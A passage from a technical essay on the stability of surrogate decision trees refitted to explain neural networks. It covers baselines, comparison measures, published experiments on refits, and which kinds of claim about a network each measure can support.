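Turney gives the same kind of bound for the number of inputs used to compare two models. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the estimated agreement is at most 0.005. Beyond that point, adding refits will usually improve the estimate more than adding inputs.

### Shuffled outputs and equal numbers of leaves

Two trees may look alike because of how the program grows them rather than because of the network's outputs. A program that tries every possible cut tends to favour features with many distinct values, since these offer more chances for a cut to look good by accident.

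One can measure this effect by shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs of each sample, which leaves nothing to learn, and fitting trees to the shuffled samples. Each refit needs its own shuffle. The trees need as many leaves as the real surrogates, because an ordinary stopping rule might reduce them to a single leaf. The baseline is the average similarity between the trees fitted to shuffled samples.

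Suppose there are ten features and the outputs have been shuffled. If the program is equally likely to choose any feature for the root, two trees have the same root feature 10% of the time. If it chooses one feature half the time and the other nine equally often, they match 28% of the time. An observed match of 35% would then be barely above the baseline. Rescaled like kappa, it is (0.35 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.10.

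Small trees are also easier to reproduce than large ones. If each split has an independent 95% chance of being the same in a refit, a tree with 31 splits matches only about 20% of the time. Zhou and colleagues use this calculation in *Approximation Trees* to judge their results. A procedure can therefore appear more stable than another because it stops earlier. A larger sample may also lead to a more complex tree unless the user limits the tree's size.

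In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) use the Rand index to compare surrogate trees that have a linear model in each leaf. Because the index depends on the number of leaves, they compare only trees with the same number of leaves. They also report the range of leaf counts and treat a wide range as a sign of instability.

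The range is necessary because comparing only trees with equal numbers of leaves can hide differences. Suppose a procedure produces A half the time and E, which has a different number of leaves, the other half. Every pair included in the average then consists of identical trees and scores 1, while the pairs that differ are excluded. Reporting the share of excluded pairs would reveal this. It may be simpler to grow every tree to the same number of leaves and repeat the comparison for several sizes, although forcing a size can add splits that the network's outputs don't justify.

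### Averages that hide two groups

Suppose ten refits produce tree A and ten produce tree B. The adjusted Rand index is 1 for the 90 pairs of identical trees and 0.47 for the 100 mixed pairs, so the average is 0.72, although no pair scores near that. Another procedure might produce 20 different trees with the same average, but with every pair scoring close to it. In the first case, a reader can examine both trees and find that they are equivalent, while in the second there may be no typical tree to examine.

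A histogram of the pair scores would distinguish the two cases. If exact matches are common, a list of the distinct trees and how often each occurred is easier to read.

Averaging thresholds can mislead in the same way. If half of the refits cut a feature at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the average is 0.5, which no tree uses. Lu and Lee run the split search many times and look at the distribution of the results, which can show whether a split alternates between a few values or varies across an interval. For the final tree, they use the most frequent threshold instead of the mean.

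*Approximation Trees* reports 25 different trees among 100 refits for data on white wine. The two most common occurred 30 and 28 times, and the third most common only 5 times. Only about 17% of all pairs match exactly, and that average doesn't show that two trees account for 58 of the 100 refits.

### Refits of trees fitted to random forests

The white-wine trees come from an experiment on eight data sets. For each, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 200 trees, kept it fixed, and fitted 100 surrogate trees by each of two methods. They generated inputs by slightly perturbing the real cases. The first method used a single sample nine times as large as the training data (3,150 to 28,197 inputs) for the whole tree. The second drew more inputs at each split until the choice seemed settled, up to a limit of 500,000.

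Each tree had at most six layers, counting the root. Two trees counted as the same only if every split had the same feature and threshold. Exact matches were possible because the program considered only thresholds that a tree grown from the original training data could have used.

| Data set | Different trees, one sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Three most common, adaptive sample |
|---|---|---|---|
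| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86, 5, 4 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69, 15, 9 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13, 10, 9 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86, 12, 1 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26, 22, 15 |
| Heart and contraction monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68, 12, 5 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18, 15, 11 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30, 28, 5 |

With one sample, almost every refit gave a new tree on seven of the eight data sets. The adaptive method was much more stable, but it still produced dozens of different trees on some data sets. These counts may overstate how much the trees differ in what they express, because moving one threshold to a neighbouring value makes a new tree. Some of the 41 trees for the car data could even be predictively equivalent.

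None of this was visible in the fidelity scores. Trees from both methods matched the forest on about 80% of cases or more, with no significant difference between the methods. In a simulation with five features, raising the limit from 10,000 to a million inputs per split gave all 100 refitted surrogates the same structure, while their average fidelity stayed at about 95%.

Lu and Lee, whose method first appeared in a 2022 preprint, measured the stability of single splits instead of whole trees. They fitted a random forest to 50 points from an artificial function of two features, then built a surrogate tree with nine splits to interpret the forest. At each node they repeatedly drew new inputs, labelled them with the forest and searched for the best split, a process they recommend repeating about 100 times. Eight of the nine splits used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of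 the time. The thresholds stayed within narrow ranges.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because there were only two features to choose from. Lu and Lee also kept the earlier splits fixed while testing each later one. In an ordinary refit, a small shift at the root changes which inputs reach every node below, and Lu and Lee explain that the variation grows with depth. But their finished tree uses the most common result at each node, which should vary less than the result of a single search. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that two whole trees would match, whether they were grown by Lu and Lee's method or the ordinary way.

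None of these trees was used to explain a stand-alone neural network, and neither were those in the earlier mammography and breast-cancer experiments. In their applications, Lu and Lee explained forests, a support vector machine (which separates classes or predicts quantities without using a tree) and a weighted combination of eight models. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fit whole trees repeatedly to one fixed neural network. Rayegan and colleagues fitted their trees directly to data, and the LIME paper measures explanations of single predictions.

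Hemker and colleagues found that ECLAIRE's rule sets can change with the seed, which is the closest evidence for neural networks. This shows that the problem also occurs with networks, but it doesn't show how common the problem is for trees or how many inputs would solve it.

The results for forests may not carry over to networks. A forest's output changes in steps at thresholds on single features, just as a tree's does. A network's boundary between classes can run diagonally across several features, and a tree has to approximate it with a series of single-feature cuts. Many different sets of cuts may fit about equally well, so trees fitted to networks could need larger samples to become as stable as trees fitted to forests.

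## Which kind of stability supports which claim about the network

The measures defined so far often give conflicting results about which refits are alike. The table gives the scores for A against the other five test trees, with x1, x2 and x3 independent. In the first eleven rows, higher values mean the trees are more alike. The last eight rows are distances, so lower values mean the trees are more alike.

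| Measure | B | C | D | E | F | Farthest from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 | 0.975 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | F |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | F |
| Shared features (Jaccard) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | D |
| Matching nodes (consolidated trees) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | B, D |
| Positional similarity (Briand) | 0 | 0.975 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | B |
| Shared rules, exact thresholds | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | C, D |
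| Shared rules, tolerance of a tenth | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | D |
| Shared rules, covered inputs | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 | D |
| Region stability, tests | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | C, D |
| Region stability, inputs | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | C, D |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1 | D |
| Path distance (Shannon and Banks) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | B, D |
| Edit distance | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | B, E |
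| Nodes to check | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | B, C, D |
| Nodes outside the common part (Hara and Yoshida) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 | B, C, D |
| Path matching | 1.6% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 12.5% | F |
| Interval distance | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.17 | D |
| Variation of information (bits) | 1 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | D |
| Region compatibility | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 | D |

Each of the five trees is farthest from A on at least one measure, alone or tied. F is closest to A, or tied for closest, on 12 of the 19 measures, but it is farthest on agreement. B has a perfect score on the first three measures and is farthest on six others. It makes more sense to start from the claim someone wants to make about the network than to average the rows, because the average would depend on how many measures of each kind are in the table.

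### Claims about outputs

The weakest claim is that the network gives a certain output for certain inputs. Fidelity measures this directly, and refits with high fidelity must agree with each other on most of the inputs used to measure it. Comparing refits is still useful for inputs unlike those, because any disagreement means at least one refit does not match the network's output.

This claim is about the network, not the world. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs but only 67% in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed apparently included much of what made the network accurate.

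A surrogate can also have the same fidelity in two groups but quite different accuracy. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both that range and the highest-income tenth. It predicted house prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately than the network in the highest-income tenth. For the lowest-income tenth, fidelity was only 0.29.

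These surrogates were linear, and a tree can fit steps and curves that a straight line can't, so the figures don't apply to trees. The distinction still applies, because fidelity measures how closely a surrogate of any form matches the network.

### Claims about features

*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes the common assumption that features appearing high and often in a surrogate tree are important in the original model. Feature agreement between refits is the relevant measure for this claim. A feature's position is a poor guide to its importance, since trees A and B have different roots but compute the same function. But even a feature that every refit uses may have no effect on the network's output.

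*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race in the same way. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the score is nonlinear in age, a linear model may attribute some of the effect of age to race. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Rudin can't show that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model is poor evidence that COMPAS depends on it.

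Refitting would probably not have exposed the problem, because a new sample of thousands of defendants would likely give race a similar coefficient. Supporting a claim about features therefore also requires testing inputs that break the correlations, which ProPublica couldn't do because the formula was secret.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement on outputs reveals about agreement on reasons. Their surrogates are openly available language models, rather than trees, that researchers might study in place of closed models. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence in "yes" changed.

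For the median pair of models, one model's confidence explained 72% of the variance in the other's. When a sentence was removed, the effects on one model explained only 45% of the variance in the effects on the other. This fell to 17% when single words were removed.

Part of this gap comes from the questions. Two models that usually know the answer will both lean towards "yes" when it is right and "no" when it is wrong, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The two figures are 50% and 43% among questions whose correct answer is "yes", and 41% and 43% among the others. When both models answer correctly, they agree more on the effects of sentences than on confidence. So the headline comparison overstates the difference, although models with similar outputs can clearly still rely on different sentences.

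The method also applies to refitted trees, since one can change a feature and compare how the network and each tree respond. The percentages don't apply, because two language models may use different sentences without either being wrong, whereas two refits describe the same network. If the refits conflict about which features the network uses, at least one of them is wrong.

### Claims about thresholds and groups

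A claim that the output changes at a certain value requires thresholds that are stable to within a tolerance that suits the purpose. A shift from 60 to 62 years may not matter for a general description of a network, but it matters to a patient aged 61. Measures that ignore thresholds, such as the path distance, cannot support this kind of claim.

A threshold can be stable without corresponding to anything in the network. Suppose the network outputs class 1 when x1 + x2 is above 1. The best first split is at 0.5, on either feature, so refits with large samples will put the root threshold very close to 0.5. But the network's output doesn't change at a fixed value of x1. It changes at x1 = 0.8 when x2 is 0.2, and at x1 = 0.2 when x2 is 0.8.

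One can check this by holding the other features fixed and doing a binary search over x1's range, running the network at the midpoint and then repeating on whichever half contains the change. If the output changes only once, ten steps locate the change to within a thousandth of the range. Repeating the search for several values of x2 shows whether the threshold changes with x2.

The claim that the network treats a group of inputs alike can mean that they get the same output. Testing this requires merging leaves with the same class before comparing regions, and A and B then match perfectly. The claim can also mean that the inputs in a leaf form a natural group, such as one type of patient. In that case the separate leaves matter, and the relevant figure is the adjusted Rand index of 0.47. This stronger claim fails because both trees match the network, so its outputs give no reason to prefer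 A's groups to B's.

### Claims about order

The positional measures compare the order of the splits, but no set of outputs can show whether the network follows that order. A and B give the same output for every input, so any observed outputs are equally likely whether the network works like A or like B. Some readers will still take a tree that splits on x1 before x2 to mean that the network checks x1 first.

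*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a test accepts a false claim about how a network works at most 5% of the time. If a network for which the claim is false would produce exactly the same observations as one for which it is true, the test accepts the claim at most 5% of the time even when it is true, no matter how many trials are run.

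Their example compares two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one that is a simple chain. At a fixed delay, both give the same outputs for the same inputs, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. They also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

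These are differences between networks, but the refits all describe the same network. The proof still applies to A and B as competing explanations of how that network works. In a standard feedforward network, all the features enter the first layer together, so there may be no order to discover.

The order of splits can be stable for reasons unrelated to the network's internal steps. Suppose the network outputs class 1 when x1 is above 0.7 and x2 is above 0.4. Splitting on x1 first lowers the impurity by 0.151, and splitting on x2 first lowers it by 0.043, so with large samples almost every refit will start with x1. This happens because the condition on x1 excludes more inputs. If we keep the same network but draw inputs so that 60% meet the condition on x1 and 30% meet the condition on x2, the two figures swap and the refits start with x2.

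*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the same general point, that a model's input-output function doesn't reveal how the model carries it out. It adds that philosophers consider behavioural data indispensable for sketching a possible mechanism. A surrogate could help provide such a sketch. Tree A suggests that the network combines two conditions with "and", and researchers can then look for those conditions inside it. One of He and colleagues' methods is to replace the activity of a few internal units with the activity that a different input produces, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

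### Whether chance makes an explanation spurious

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou and colleagues consider an explanation that might differ by chance although the prediction stays the same. They conclude that it "may be reasonably regarded as spurious". The argument seems to have four steps:

1. With a new sample, the fitting procedure could have produced a different explanation of the same prediction.
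2. The network hasn't changed, so the difference must come from chance in the sampling.
3. An explanation of the network should depend only on the network.
4. An explanation that depends partly on chance is therefore spurious.

The first two steps are hard to dispute when refits differ, because the network is fixed. The third is less clear, since chance may affect an explanation's content or only its form.

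For an input with x1 and x2 both at 0.3, tree A gives class 0 because x1 is at most 0.5, and tree B gives class 0 because x2 is at most 0.5. Chance determined which reason the reader gets, but both are true, and either condition alone is enough for class 0. Tree A's explanation misleads only a reader who assumes it is complete and expects the output to change if x1 rises. The output would stay the same because x2 is also low. Listing both reasons solves the problem without rejecting either tree.

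D is a more serious case. If x3 is 0.3 in the same input, D's explanation is that x3 is at most 0.5. If the network uses x1 and ignores x3, that explanation is false of the network, and chance has affected its content. But the fourth step is still too strong. A is correct about the network even though another sample might have led to D. Someone who has only one of these trees lacks a good reason to believe it, but that doesn't make it false. The doubt also doesn't apply to the split on x2 at 0.5, which A and D share.

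Zhou and colleagues allow an exception for trees that replace the original model. One of their trees shortens an 88-question survey for severe depression to at most five questions, while keeping 90% consistency. Chance might have led to a different tree, but if a clinic uses this one, a patient's path through it is the actual reason for the result. The order of its splits is also the order in which patients answer the questions.

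### What Turney's engineers were right to worry about

Turney's process engineers wanted to find the causes of low yield, so accurate predictions were not enough, and they lost confidence in trees that were accurate but kept changing. Yet Turney responded with a measure that compares only outputs. A procedure that alternated between A and B would get a perfect score because their outputs match, but the engineers might still have distrusted it.

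Turney's view that such differences are superficial seems right for A and B. Once the engineers learned that the two trees were equivalent, they would have no reason to think the causes had changed. They would have good reason to worry about D, and the lower agreement of 0.75 reflects this. Agreement therefore separates quite well the changes that should worry the engineers from those that shouldn't.

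Agreement is less useful for finding out what has changed. A tree that dropped x1 and split only on x2 would also have an agreement of 0.75 with A. An engineer would need the feature comparison to tell whether the second tree had replaced a cause or dropped one.

### Stable and wrong

Perfect stability is easy to achieve, because a program given the same inputs and seed will normally return the same tree every time. Turney also points out that a stronger bias towards certain models increases stability whether or not they are the right ones. An example is a one-split tree fitted to the network that outputs class 1 when x1 is above 0.7 and x2 is above 0.4. With large samples, nearly every refit will split on x1 close to 0.7 and predict class 1 above it. These trees have 88% fidelity but don't use x2.

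A program can also make the same mistake in every refit. If x1 and x3 are equal in every sample, and the program breaks ties by choosing whichever column comes first, it will always choose x3 over x1 when x3 comes first. A hundred refits would then all look like D, even though the network ignores x3. Larger samples wouldn't correct the error unless they included inputs on which x1 and x3 differ.

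In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured fidelity and stability separately for linear surrogates of random forests. On each of seven data sets, they chose the features with the largest average SHAP values and fitted a linear model to the forest's outputs. They refitted this model to 50 bootstrap samples and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

On California housing data, the surrogate explained 78% of the variance in the forest's outputs, but its coefficients changed by an average of 65% of their original overall size. On bike-sharing data, it explained 40% of the variance, and its coefficients changed by 13%. Within single data sets, the correlation between fidelity and stability ranged from −0.12 to 0.65.

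Kim and colleagues also give a proof that neither stability nor fidelity can substitute for the other. They first construct a model whose output depends mostly on the square of a feature, so a straight line fitted to it has a stable slope but low fidelity. They then take a linear surrogate with perfect fidelity and two highly correlated features, and show that a tiny change in the features' measured correlations with the output can greatly change the coefficients. This second part is less convincing as a claim about refits, because if a linear surrogate matches the model perfectly, any new sample gives the same coefficients, provided the features aren't exact copies. Perfect fidelity doesn't determine a tree's structure in the same way, since A and B both match the network perfectly but have different structures. The conclusion therefore holds more strongly for trees than for the linear surrogates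 in the proof.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* gives more direct evidence, because some of its surrogates are ordinary trees and the model they explain is a neural network with four hidden layers. On eight data sets, the trees' stability scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 and their fidelity (the share of variance explained) from 0.40 to 0.89. On the wine data, stability was 0.997 but fidelity was 0.40. A more flexible surrogate raised fidelity on images of digits from 0.44 to 0.58 but lowered stability from 0.96 to 0.82. The paper attributes the near-perfect stability of many linear variants to their inflexibility. These surrogates each explain a single prediction, so whole trees may well be less stable.

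Chlenski and colleagues found a similar problem inside language models. Attention, which controls how much a model draws on each part of the text, was very similar across the open models, with a median of 90% of variance explained. But attention in one model explained well under 1% of the variance in how much removing a sentence affected another model. An internal signal can therefore be highly reproducible and still predict almost nothing about which sentences matter.

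### What the refits have in common

Instability limits what a single tree can show, even if stability proves little. If half of the refits use x1 and half use x3, a single tree that uses x1 is no reason to prefer x1 over x3.

Turney's main reason for wanting stability was to detect change in a factory. If a procedure gives similar trees when the process stays the same, a very different tree suggests that the process has changed. The same reasoning applies to an updated network. Suppose surrogates of the old and new versions agree on 80% of inputs on average. This suggests that the network has changed if refits of the old version agree with each other on 98% of inputs, but not if they agree on only 80%.

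One can report only what holds for every refit instead of choosing one tree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this for models that predict about equally well, showing users a statement about feature importance only if it holds for every such model. Some pairs of features then have no ranking because their order differs between models.

Suppose the refits are A, B, C, D and E. All five give class 0 whenever x2 is at most 0.5, although only B contains this as a rule. All five give class 1 when x1 is above 0.55 and x2 and x3 are both above 0.5. They agree on about 74% of independent inputs. They disagree only when x2 is above 0.5, either because x1 is just above 0.5 or because x1 and x3 are on opposite sides of 0.5.

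Requiring every refit to agree becomes stricter as the number of refits grows. A statement that holds in 99% of refits has only a 37% chance of holding in all 100, so it may be better to report the percentage. Refits can also agree on a statement that is wrong, as with the program that always chooses x3. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, the data aren't enough to choose between the good models, but with surrogates, one can run the network on the inputs where the refits differ to see which ones match it.

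### Changing a feature and watching the network

The direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to replace that feature's value in each of a set of inputs with a random one, leave the other features unchanged, and count how often the output changes. The table shows the results for three networks that all require x2 to be above 0.5 for class 1 but differ in their second condition. In the original inputs, x1 and x3 are equal, so the three networks give identical outputs before the change.

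| Second condition for class 1 | Outputs changed by replacing x1 | Outputs changed by replacing x3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 above 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| x3 above 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| Average of x1 and x3 above 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A and D would both have perfect fidelity on the original data in all three cases. But the replacement test shows that A correctly describes the first network, D the second, and neither the third. The test requires very little computing. If no output changes in 1,000 random trials, one can be 95% confident that the feature affects fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs.

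Some of the altered inputs may be impossible in practice, as with any method that breaks correlations. Chlenski and colleagues similarly warn that removing sentences can leave a text unlike anything the model normally receives.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network outputs class 1 when x1 or x3 is high. If both are high, lowering only one has no effect, so neither would seem to matter for that input, but lowering both changes the output. Refits can help identify such features, because features that replace each other from one tree to the next are good candidates for changing as a group.
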